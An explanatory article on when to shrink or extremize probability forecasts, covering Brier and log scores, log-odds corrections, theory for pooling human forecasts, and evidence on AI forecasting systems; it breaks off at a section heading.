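# Shrinking or Extremizing AI Probability Forecasts Before Acting on Them

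## What shrinking and extremizing do to a forecast

Shrinking moves a stated probability forecast toward a reference point, usually 50% or the rate at which similar events happen. Extremizing moves it away from that point, toward 0% or 100%. If an AI system puts the chance of an event at 70%, a typical adjustment would shrink that to about 60% or extremize it to about 81%. A government could easily decide to stockpile a vaccine at one of those probabilities and not at the other.

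Whether shrinking or extremizing helps depends on how the forecaster tends to err. To understand why, a reader needs some idea of what makes a probability good or bad.

### Base rates and calibration

A probability forecast concerns an event that will either happen or not by some date. ForecastBench, a continually renewed benchmark, takes such yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. One example from September 2025, given in *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley a month later. Suppose a forecaster gives her a 97% chance of keeping the record and she loses it. The forecast may still have been good, since things with a 3% chance sometimes happen. One outcome is very weak evidence of whether a probability was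 right, so people judge forecasters on many questions.

Forecasters usually start from the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind happen, and then consider the details of the case. For the swimming question, the base rate would be how often that sort of record is broken within a month. Collections of questions have base rates too. In Metaculus's spring 2026 forecasting tournament for AI systems, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No. A forecaster who knew only that a question came from this tournament would have done well to start at a 33% probability of Yes.

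Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. A forecaster who says 90% a hundred times is overconfident if only 75 of the events happen. If 67 events happen out of a hundred given 60%, the forecaster is underconfident. People often call this hedging, which means stating a probability nearer 50% than the evidence supports.

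However, calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful to someone who has to decide about a single case. Suppose 33 of 100 questions resolve Yes. A forecaster who answers 33% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which questions are more likely to resolve Yes. A better forecaster, who is also perfectly calibrated, gives 60% to 40 of the questions, of which 24 resolve Yes, and 15% to the other 60, of which 9 do.

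### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the example above, the forecaster who always says 33% scores about 0.22, and the one who sorts the questions scores about 0.17. Some papers convert the Brier score to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so that higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50.

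The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 70% scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. Scores closer to zero are better. Metaculus uses a version of this score to compare two forecasters. On a question that resolves Yes, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of one forecaster's probability to the other's. If a team of bots forecast 70% and a team of people forecast 80%, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13 points.

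Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what they really believe, but the two rules penalize errors in each direction differently. Suppose the right probability is 70%. The expected Brier score is 0.21 for saying 70% and rises to 0.25 for saying either 50% or 90%, because the expected penalty depends only on the distance from the right probability. The expected logarithmic score is −0.61 for saying 70%, −0.69 for saying 50% and −0.76 for saying 90%, so the penalty for overshooting is nearly twice the penalty for hedging. The difference between the rules is much larger near the ends of the scale. When an event fails to happen, having said 99.9% instead of 99% worsens the Brier score by 0.018 and the logarithmic score by 2.3. An extremizing correction can therefore look good on one score and bad on the other, with the same forecasts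 and outcomes.

### Log odds and the correction formula

Forecasting researchers correct probabilities in log odds because a 15-point increase that is reasonable for a 60% forecast would push a 90% forecast above 100%. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The log odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2, 10% is about −2.2, and there is no upper or lower limit.

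Independent pieces of evidence also add up in log odds. Suppose a piece of evidence is nine times more likely to appear if the event will happen than if it won't. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds by nine, which adds 2.2 to the log odds. Starting from 50%, one such piece takes a forecast to 90%, and a second, independent one takes it to 98.8%. The second piece moves the forecast by fewer percentage points, but it is equally strong evidence.

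One formula covers both corrections:

logit p′ = logit p₀ + a × (logit p − logit p₀)

Here p is the stated forecast and p′ is the corrected one. The correction moves forecasts toward or away from a probability p₀, called the anchor. It multiplies the forecast's distance from the anchor by the slope, a. A slope above 1 extremizes the forecast, a slope below 1 shrinks it, and a slope of 1 leaves it unchanged.

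With an anchor of 50%, logit p₀ is zero and only the multiplication remains. Take a forecast of 60%, whose log odds are 0.405. A slope of 1.73, a value from the research on pooling human forecasts, gives 0.70, which converts back to 67%. For a forecast of 90%, a slope of 0.5 turns 2.2 into 1.1, which is 75%. More examples, all with the anchor at 50%:

| Stated forecast | After slope 0.5 (shrinking) | After slope 1.73 (extremizing) |
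|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 25% | 2% |
| 30% | 40% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 67% |
| 70% | 60% | 81% |
| 90% | 75% | 98% |
| 99% | 91% | 99.97% |

Extremizing moves forecasts in the middle of the scale the most in percentage points. Odds change most at the ends, where the slope of 0.5 multiplies a 1% forecast by nine and the slope of 1.73 divides it by almost thirty. A forecast equal to the anchor doesn't move, so changing the anchor changes which forecasts go up and which go down.

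Psychologists use the same formula to describe how people distort probabilities. *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making*, a neuroscience paper, rearranges it into a weighted sum of the log odds of the objective probability and the log odds of the anchor. *Dissecting Bayes*, which tested how people estimate probabilities from a small sample of points, credits Zhang and Maloney with the "linear in log odds" version. Participants in that study overestimated small and medium probabilities, which is the effect a slope below 1 has on every probability below the anchor.

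A correction reverses the distortion in a forecaster's stated probabilities, so its slope is the reciprocal of that distortion in log odds. The overconfident forecaster described earlier, whose 90% events happened 75% of the time, gave probabilities twice as far from 50%, in log odds, as the evidence warranted, and needs a slope of 0.5. The underconfident one, whose 60% events happened 67% of the time, gave probabilities only about 58% as far from 50% as warranted, and needs a slope of about 1.73. Swapping the two slopes would make both sets of forecasts worse.

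The formula cannot supply knowledge that the forecaster lacks. As long as the slope is positive and the same for every question, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order. If every forecast is 33%, the corrected forecasts will also all be the same number. The gains are also smaller than the changes in probability might suggest, because moving a forecast to the true probability improves the expected Brier score by only the square of the change. Moving from 60% to a true 67% improves it by 0.07², or about 0.005, and moving from 90% to a true 75% improves it by about 0.02.

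Many papers on AI forecasting use the name Platt scaling for their correction. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by a slope and adds a constant:

logit p′ = a × logit p + b

Multiplying out the brackets in the formula above gives this one, where the constant b = (1 − a) × logit p₀ includes the anchor. The constant is zero with an anchor of 50%, and −0.35 with an anchor of 33% and a slope of 0.5. You can calculate the anchor from the slope and the constant unless the slope is exactly 1. In that case there is no anchor, and the constant shifts every forecast in the same direction.

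Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) show in *AIA Forecaster* that extremizing the average log odds of several forecasts is the same as Platt scaling with a constant of zero. Researchers usually fit both the slope and the constant to past questions with known outcomes. The fitted slope can be above or below 1, so two papers that both report using Platt scaling may be pushing forecasts in opposite directions.

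### How an AI forecaster arrives at its number

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes the typical AI forecaster as a frontier model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that uses prompts and tools to take the model through a long research process. Most of these systems search for information, answer the question several times and combine the answers, and many then apply a statistical correction.

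Search comes first because a language model's knowledge stops at a date before its release. Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater tested their system with and without search on live prediction markets in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed within days, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is much worse than always forecasting 50%. The better systems let the model choose each query based on the results of earlier ones.

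The bots that Metaculus itself runs are very simple. They search the internet, put the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, ask a model for a forecast five times and submit a combination of the five. For yes-or-no questions, the prompt has the model note how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one way each for the question to end in No and in Yes. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This reminder is an informal kind of shrinking, so any later correction applies to a forecast that the prompt may already have shrunk.

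Asking several times matters because the same system can give quite different answers to the same question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) follows five independent runs on one question. All started at 50%, then diverged as their searches found different evidence, and the standard deviation between them was 20 percentage points.

Averaging such runs helps for a purely mathematical reason. If three runs give 60%, 80% and 95%, their average is 78%. Whether or not the event happens, the Brier score of that average is better than the average of the three runs' Brier scores by 0.02, the variance of the three numbers. In Alur and colleagues' tests on 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got a larger improvement of 6.6%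 by averaging ten runs of a system built on GPT-5.1. The benefit of adding more runs soon shrinks. On a separate set of 1,610 prediction-market questions, Alur and colleagues' scores improved sharply from one run to five, but only modestly from five to fifteen.

The averaging method affects how confident the result is. Averaging the log odds of those same three runs and converting back to a probability gives 83%, five points further from 50% than the plain average. So a developer who switches from averaging probabilities to averaging log odds has extremized the forecast a little, perhaps without thinking of it as a correction.

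Some developers have another model combine the forecasts, with mixed results. When Alur and colleagues asked a supervising model to read the ten forecasts and produce a better one, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, and its reasoning tended to give outlying opinions too much weight. They got the score down to 0.1125 by having the supervisor look for points on which the runs disagreed and search for the answers. Their system uses the supervisor's revised forecast only when the supervisor reports high confidence in it. Murphy tried a similar supervising model, and it did worse than plain averaging. Yuan and colleagues had their supervising model compare related questions, because AI forecasters that answer each question separately regularly contradict themselves. For instance, they may give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than of winning by at least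 1%. A small model trained to reconcile such conflicts, using the reasoning behind each forecast, improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

Systems that apply a statistical correction do so last, and two systems can move the same strong forecast in opposite directions. Alur and colleagues multiply the log odds of the combined forecast by a slope of √3 (about 1.73), with no added constant, which moves any forecast above about 91% past 98%. Murphy tried a slope of at most 1, which can only shrink the forecast and which falls as the runs disagree more. Murphy's system also limits the forecast each run submits to between 2% and 98%.

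Some systems are also given prediction market prices, which makes it unclear whether a correction applies to the model's forecast or the market's. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied market prices when its prompt included them. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Extremizing such a forecast amounts to betting that the market's prices are too close to 50%, whether or not the model's own forecasts are.

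### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters, at least on the kinds of questions used in tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the head-to-head scale, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). This means the bots put roughly 0.25% less probability than the professionals on what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, or about 18% less probability. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer 2026 tournament.

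In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The best system was from Cassi AI, with systems from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation across different sets of questions. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, to relying on the 2024 baseline. It also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. These objections to the ForecastBench result are fair, but they apply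 much less to the Metaculus result, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season and the professionals could read and comment on each other's forecasts.

Parity in average score doesn't show whether the remaining errors come from too much caution or too much confidence, and people who build and use these systems disagree about this. Alur and colleagues argue that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious", so their forecasts should be moved closer to 0 or 1. Others worry that the forecasts are too confident, which would call for shrinking them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) lists among the flaws of AI forecasting agents that "they're sometimes too confident in their reasoning".

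## The case for extremizing pooled human forecasts

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, trace one method of extremizing human forecasts back to 1978 and call the practice ad hoc. Researchers would average the forecasts, find the average too close to 50%, and move it toward 0% or 100% because that improved the score.

Later theory explains why this worked. An average of forecasts can be too cautious even when each forecast is as confident as it should be, because each forecaster knows things that the others don't.

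### Two forecasters and a coin

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis on forming beliefs with limited information, illustrates this with a coin. The coin lands heads some fraction of the time, and at the start every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two forecasters each see one flip and then give a probability that the next flip will land heads. A forecaster who sees heads should say 2/3. (Under these assumptions, the chance of another head after k heads in n flips is (k + 1)/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession.)

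Suppose both forecasters say 2/3. If they watched the same flip, they have seen one head between them, and the pooled forecast should stay at 2/3. If they watched different flips, they have seen two heads, and the pooled forecast should be 3/4. The average of their forecasts is 2/3 in both cases.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar give a similar example. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and one is drawn at random. If it lands heads once, the probability that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. Two forecasters who both saw that flip should still say 2/3 when they pool their forecasts, but two who saw separate flips of the coin, both heads, should say 4/5. In log odds, 4/5 is twice 2/3 (1.39 versus 0.69), so the right slope is 2 if the forecasters saw separate flips and 1 if they saw the same one.

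Someone who receives only the two numbers can't tell which case applies. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar therefore conclude that identifying the best pooled forecast requires an assumption about how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

### Why the average is too close to the middle

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, attribute the problem to noise and to missing information.

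Noise in individual forecasts can pull their average toward 50%, because the probability scale is compressed at its ends. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, or 2.94 in log odds, and three forecasters judge it with errors of −1.5, 0 and +1.5 in log odds. They will say 81%, 95% and 99%. The upward error raises the forecast by only four points, while the equally large downward error lowers it by fourteen, so the average is 92%. A slope of about 1.23 in log odds would bring it back to 95%. If the evidence supported 50%, the same errors would cancel out in the average.

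This kind of error doesn't affect the median, which is still 95% in the example. Baron and colleagues say it arguably doesn't affect the average of the log odds either. Someone who already pools forecasts in log odds has therefore dealt with most of the problem and shouldn't correct for it again. Noise in a single forecast, as opposed to an average, is usually a reason to shrink it.

Sensible forecasters know that they have seen only part of the evidence, so they stay closer to 50% than someone who had seen all of it. Taking the mean, median or average log odds of their forecasts keeps that caution, which is appropriate for each person alone but can be too much for the group. If everyone in a group says 60% and each has a different reason, a person who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60%.

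According to Baron and colleagues, the same correction formula can roughly remove the distortions caused by noise and by missing information, with different slopes for the mean and the median. Comparing the slopes helps separate the two causes. Noise doesn't distort the median, so the slope that corrects the median measures missing information, and any additional slope required to correct the mean comes from noise.

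A theorem that Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 supports the point about missing information. An average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and underconfident unless the forecasts are all the same. Neyman's coin shows how this can happen. Each forecaster is calibrated, because the next flip lands heads two-thirds of the time after a forecast of 2/3. When the forecasters watch separate flips, however, their average is 2/3 only if both saw heads, and then the next flip lands heads three-quarters of the time.

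The general reason is that the average doesn't vary as much as it should. When a calibrated forecaster moves from 50% to 60%, the event really is ten points more likely, so outcomes move one for one with the forecast. In statistical terms, the covariance between the forecast and the outcome equals the variance of the forecast. For an average of calibrated forecasts, the covariance with the outcome is the mean of the individual variances. The variance of the average itself is smaller than that whenever forecasters disagree, since their differences partly cancel out:

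covariance of the average with the outcome = mean of the individual variances > variance of the average

Outcomes therefore move by more than one point for every point that the average moves. In the coin example with separate flips, each forecaster's variance is 1/36 and the variance of the average is 1/54, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the average's distance from 1/2 by 1.5 moves it from 2/3 to exactly 3/4.

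Satopää and Ungar (2015) extend this point to weighted averages and to forecasts of quantities other than probabilities. They argue that a weighted average doesn't behave as if it collects information from the forecasters, so it needs to move away from the long-run mean. That mean is 50% in the coin example but not on many real questions, which affects the choice of anchor.

### How much to extremize

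The right correction is large when forecasters' information is entirely separate and zero when they all know the same things. Neyman's thesis gives a formula for the cases in between. Its simplest version assumes that Yes and No are equally likely at the start and that each of n forecasters receives one numerical signal. Each signal is centered on +μ if the answer is Yes and on −μ if it is No, with normally distributed noise of variance σ². The noise in any two signals has correlation r.

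A forecaster who receives a signal s compares how likely that signal is under Yes and under No. With normal noise, the log odds of Yes come out as

log odds = 2μs/σ²

Each forecast, in log odds, is thus proportional to the signal it is based on, and someone who knows μ and σ² can calculate the signal from the forecast.

Now take the average of all n signals. It is still centered on +μ or −μ, but its noise has a smaller variance, σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Since the forecasters are interchangeable, this average contains everything useful in the individual signals. The pooled forecast comes from putting the average signal and its smaller variance into the same rule. The variance is in the denominator, so the result is the average of the forecasters' log odds multiplied by

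slope = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

with an anchor of 50%.

When r is 0, the slope is n, which amounts to adding up everyone's log odds. The two-headed coin is an example, since separate flips are independent once we know which coin came out of the basket. When r is 1, everyone has received the same signal and the slope is 1. Here are some values in between:

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
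|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.25 | 1 |

If ten forecasters all say 60%, the pooled forecast should be 98% with r at 0, 68% with r at 0.5, and 60% with r at 1. So a modest overlap removes most of the reason to extremize. Overlap also limits how much a larger group can add, because the slope cannot exceed 1/r. With r at 0.5, a hundred forecasters justify only slightly more extremizing than ten.

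The correlation r measures how similar forecasters' errors are once the answer is known. It doesn't count the agreement that comes from good forecasters all tracking the truth. For example, r is high if they all relied on the same misleading news report. In Neyman's coin example, r is 1/4 because both flips depend on the same unknown bias. The formula then gives a slope of 1.6 and a pooled forecast of 75.2%, very close to the correct 75%, although a coin flip is not a normally distributed signal.

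Forecasters in real groups are rarely interchangeable, and Neyman's general formula gives each one a separate weight. If Ann knows everything Bob knows and more, the formula gives her log odds a weight of 1 and his a weight of 0. Multiplying the average of their log odds by any fixed slope would be a mistake, because Bob's forecast adds no information to Ann's.

### A factor for when nobody knows the overlap

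In practice nobody knows r for a new question. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, therefore looked for an amount of extremizing that does reasonably well whatever the overlap turns out to be. Their approach applies to any numerical forecast. Suppose US economic growth has averaged 3% a year, and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1% for next year. The average of the three is 1.3%. Neyman and Roughgarden move it away from the 3%, which they call the prior and which plays the role of a base rate:

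pooled forecast = prior + d × (average − prior)

Setting d = 1 gives the plain average. If the three models' evidence were completely separate and added up, each model would have its own reasons to depart from the historical average, so the right factor would be 3 and the pooled forecast would be −2%. For three forecasters whose evidence overlaps by an unknown amount, Neyman and Roughgarden recommend a factor of about 1.42, which gives 0.6%.

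One way to judge a pooling rule is by how much it reduces expected squared error compared with just stating the prior. The benchmark is a person who knows all the forecasters' evidence and how it fits together. A rule that achieves half of that person's improvement scores 0.5, and the aim is to guarantee a good score in the worst case.

Without some assumption about the evidence, no rule for combining forecasts is guaranteed to work well. Suppose two forecasters each see a different random bit, 0 or 1, and an event happens exactly when the bits differ. Each bit alone is useless, so both forecasters always say 50%. The two bits together determine the answer, but no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 50%.

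Assuming diminishing returns, so that new evidence is worth less to people who already know more, isn't enough to exclude such cases. Neyman and Roughgarden construct a case with diminishing returns in which no rule does better than trusting one forecaster chosen at random.

Their stronger condition, "projective substitutes", concerns how well one group of forecasters could guess another group's pooled forecast. Telling both groups one more forecaster's evidence must never make this guess worse. The two-bit example violates the condition. At first, the forecaster with the first bit can guess the other's forecast perfectly, since it is always 50%. If both learn the first bit, the second forecaster knows the answer but the first doesn't, so the first can no longer be sure of the second's forecast.

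When the condition holds, the guarantees are as follows:

| Forecasters | One forecaster at random | Plain average | Extremized average | Factor d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.596 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 | 1.53 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 | 1.58 |

Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that no method that ignores the prior can match these extremized averages. With five forecasters, no such method can guarantee more than 0.360. With two forecasters, the best guarantee any method can offer is 0.760, even if it uses the prior.

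As the group grows, the factor approaches √3, or about 1.73. It is a compromise between the number of forecasters, which would be the right factor if their information were separate, and 1, which would be right if their information were identical. If those were the only two possibilities, the best compromise for k forecasters would be 2k/(k + 1), which approaches 2.

The proof has to cover every pattern of overlap that the condition allows. It uses the fact that forecasters either disagree a lot, in which case averaging helps, or agree because each of them already knows a good deal. For a large group, the proof only requires choosing one number, u, which sets how much weight to put on the forecasters' disagreement. The extremizing factor is then 4u/(1 + u²), and the guaranteed score is 8u³/(1 + u²)² divided by the number of forecasters. The guarantee is highest when u² = 3, which gives a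 factor of √3 and a guarantee of about 2.6 divided by the number of forecasters, compared with about 1.87 divided by the same number for the plain average.

So √3 is the safest choice for someone who knows nothing about the overlap, but someone who knows something about it can do better. √3 isn't an estimate of how underconfident real groups are. The theorem also concerns moving a plain average away from the prior, which is different from multiplying log odds by √3 with an anchor of 50%.

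### Evidence from the Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence that extremizing works on human forecasts comes from tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts from crowds. The questions covered subjects such as pandemics, changes of national leadership, international negotiations and economic shifts. One question from September 2011 was about who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, one of the teams, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events.

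In the project's tournament experiments, Mellers et al. (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to conditions that tested the effects of training, teamwork and "tracking" (grouping the best performers together). They also found that combining the forecasts with statistical algorithms improved accuracy. The project produced the tournament's best forecasts two years in a row. That record is good evidence for the whole package, but it doesn't show how much extremizing contributed, because training, teamwork and tracking also helped.

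Satopää, Baron and others ran a more direct test in 2014. They fitted a single slope to the average log odds of more than 1,300 people who had forecast 69 geopolitical events, and this beat several widely used ways of pooling. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post on choosing the slope, gives the best-performing values as roughly 1.2 to 3.9. Every value in that range extremizes, so the direction of the correction is well supported, but its size is much less certain. Under the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), those slopes would imply a correlation between forecasters' errors of anywhere from about a quarter to more than four-fifths for a large group. The post's main objection is that the slope is an additional number to choose, and choosing it after seeing the outcomes risks overfitting.

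Other work from the project helps explain why plain averages fell short. In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellers and colleagues compared four ways of getting a collective forecast from a panel of more than 2,000 people. Teams and prediction markets consistently beat averages of individual forecasts. People can share what they know in a team and learn from the price in a market, but averaging their individual forecasts gives them no chance to do either.

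*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) split the gains from each pooling method into reduced bias, reduced noise and better use of information. It found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise. This fits the theory, because extremizing is a way to make up for information that averaging leaves unused.

A team that shares information well needs less extremizing, because each member's forecast already reflects what the others know. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) cites Tetlock and Gardner's finding that extremizing did little for teams of superforecasters, who were good at sharing information. Under the slope formula, ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 need a slope of 2.7. If discussion raises the correlation to 0.8, the slope falls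 to 1.2.

The team's average may still be further from 50% than the average of ten people working alone, because each member has already adjusted their forecast after hearing the others' evidence. Extremizing the team's average with the slope used for people working alone would count that evidence twice.

### When theory says to do the opposite

Lichtendahl and colleagues ask when a pooled forecast should be less extreme than the average forecast, an adjustment they call anti-extremizing. They measure extremeness by distance from the base rate. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though 40% is closer to 50%.

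Experts' forecasts can draw on three kinds of information: prior information, which everyone has, including the person pooling the forecasts; shared information, which all the experts have but the person pooling doesn't; and private information, which only one expert has. When experts have only prior and private information, the usual reason to extremize is that every forecast includes the prior. An average gives the prior as much weight as each expert gave it, but it should get less once the experts' evidence is combined. Shared information is a reason to extremize less, because the experts have less evidence between them than their separate forecasts suggest.

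In one of their models, two experts forecast whether a borrower will default on a loan. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, and each then sees the records of two past borrowers. The first sees two defaults and says 75%. The second sees one default and one repaid loan and says 50%. The average of their forecasts is 62.5%.

If the experts saw four different borrowers, then three defaulted and the pooled forecast should be (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. If instead one borrower was in both sets of records, that borrower must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. The experts then saw three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, so the pooled forecast should be (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%. The average counts the shared default twice. So someone pooling the same two forecasts should extremize in the first case and anti-extremize in the second.

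Shared evidence doesn't always reverse the correction. If the second expert had also seen two defaults and said 75%, the pooled forecast should be 80% even with one borrower in common, because all three borrowers defaulted. Agreement still justifies more confidence than either expert has alone, as long as each has some private information.

Anti-extremizing can also be right when experts have no information in common. In another of their models, the experts see normally distributed data and the base rate is about 19%. If one expert says 36% and the other says 11%, the average is 23%, but the best pooled forecast is 22%, slightly closer to the base rate. The average is too high because the right calculation combines the evidence on a different scale from the probabilities. The effect is small, but it means that extremizing forecasts based on private information is a good rule of thumb that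 doesn't always hold.

In their more general model, interchangeable experts each get a weight of 1/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between their information. This has the same form as the slope formula. The base rate gets a weight of 1 minus the sum of the experts' weights. With more than one expert and a correlation below 1, the experts' weights add up to more than 1, so the base rate's weight is negative, which is equivalent to moving the forecast away from the base rate.

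Lichtendahl and colleagues tested this model on about 1.06 million home loans that the mortgage company Fannie Mae acquired in 2007, 8.5% of which defaulted, and on 72,983 used-car purchases, 12.3% of which turned out to be defective. The forecasts came from three statistical models instead of from people. Their method moved the forecast further from the base rate than the plain average in about 80% of cases, on both datasets. It also had the best logarithmic score on both, which they report with the sign reversed so that lower is better:

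| Pooling method | Home loans | Used cars |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Weighted average, not extremized | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Weighted average, extremized with a beta curve | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Lichtendahl and colleagues' method | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

Giving the better models more weight, without any extremizing, was enough to get more than four-fifths of the improvement over the plain average. An older extremizing method, which passes the weighted average through an S-shaped curve, scored worse than the weighted average on both datasets. The case for extremizing is therefore weaker here than in the geopolitical tournaments, as the theory would predict, since three models trained on the same records share much of their information.

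The theory also assumes that the individual forecasters are calibrated. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar defend this assumption by noting that a scoring rule such as the Brier score rewards sophisticated forecasters for stating what they believe. But forecasters can report their beliefs honestly and still be overconfident. Lichtendahl and colleagues suggest recalibrating each expert's forecasts before pooling them if the experts aren't calibrated.

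The two corrections multiply in log odds when the anchor is 50%. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, pooling calls for a slope of 1.82. If each forecaster also states log odds twice as far from zero as the evidence warrants, the individual forecasts need a slope of 0.5. The combined slope is 0.91, so the right adjustment is to shrink their average slightly, even though each forecaster has information that the others lack.

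## The case for extremizing AI forecasts

Developers have two reasons to extremize AI forecasts. First, models hedge, so even a single forecast is nearer 50% than its evidence supports. Second, a system that averages several runs has more evidence than any one run, as a group does when its members know different things. Either could be true without the other. If both are true, each needs its own slope, and the two slopes multiply when the anchor is 50%.

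Most of the evidence comes from Alur and colleagues' November 2025 technical report on Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster. The system usually ran o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, ten times on each question.

### Signs of hedging

Alur and colleagues write that models often give about 60% when the evidence supports about 85%, and often give 95% when an outcome is certain. The models' reasoning for such forecasts is along the lines of "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe".

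They give two examples, both from July 2024. In the first, o3 forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. Its reasoning included the record's 14-year survival, which implies a chance of over 99% that it survives any given week. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against the tendency of records to fall at major meets and a small risk related to how Wikipedia would be updated. Cielo kept the record. In the second, o3 forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the same month. It put the base rate at about 61%, started at 62% and ended at 60% after listing reasons for caution, such as the risk that the central bank would keep interest rates high. The index rose.

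These examples are weak evidence. A slope of 1.12 would undo the change from 98% to 97%, and a slope of 1.21 would undo the change from 62% to 60%. Both slopes are well below the √3 (about 1.73) that Alur and colleagues apply. The adjustments may not have been mistakes either. The Paris Olympics fell within Cielo's month, which is a good reason to trust his record a little less than usual. The bond forecast was one point below the base rate, and a slope of √3 would raise it to 67%, which nothing in o3's reasoning supports.

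Other people had noticed similar behavior in 2024. In Metaculus's early tournaments, the professional forecasters were willing to go below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. The bots may have been hedging, but we would also expect this difference if the professionals knew more, because forecasters with better evidence should be further from 50% on average. The professionals did beat the bots by 9 to 11 points per question in the second half of that year.

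A forecasting system that researchers built on GPT-4 in early 2024 also avoided extreme probabilities. It rarely gave probabilities under 5%, and it did worse than the human crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain. When the crowd was between 30% and 70%, the system did better than the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.199 against 0.246 on the questions its developers used for tuning. The developers suspected that safety training had taught the model to hedge. One of them later wrote in a forum discussion that models avoid extreme values even when the evidence supports them, but that this doesn't necessarily hurt calibration, which only compares forecasts with outcomes among questions given similar probabilities.

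For example, suppose a system gives 10% to a hundred questions, but half of the events have a 2% chance and the other half an 18% chance. About ten of the events will happen, so the system is calibrated, even though fifty of the questions deserve a forecast below 5%. A slope of √3 would turn every 10% into 2% and make the expected Brier score worse by about 0.006. The system needs to tell the two kinds of question apart, and a correction that treats all 10% forecasts alike can't do that. The GPT-4 system was in a similar position. Its calibration error came mostly from underconfidence, but was so small that two standard recalibration methods didn't improve its forecasts.

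Extremizing is justified if events given 70% happen clearly more than 70% of the time. A lack of extreme forecasts doesn't by itself justify it.

### Why a model might hedge

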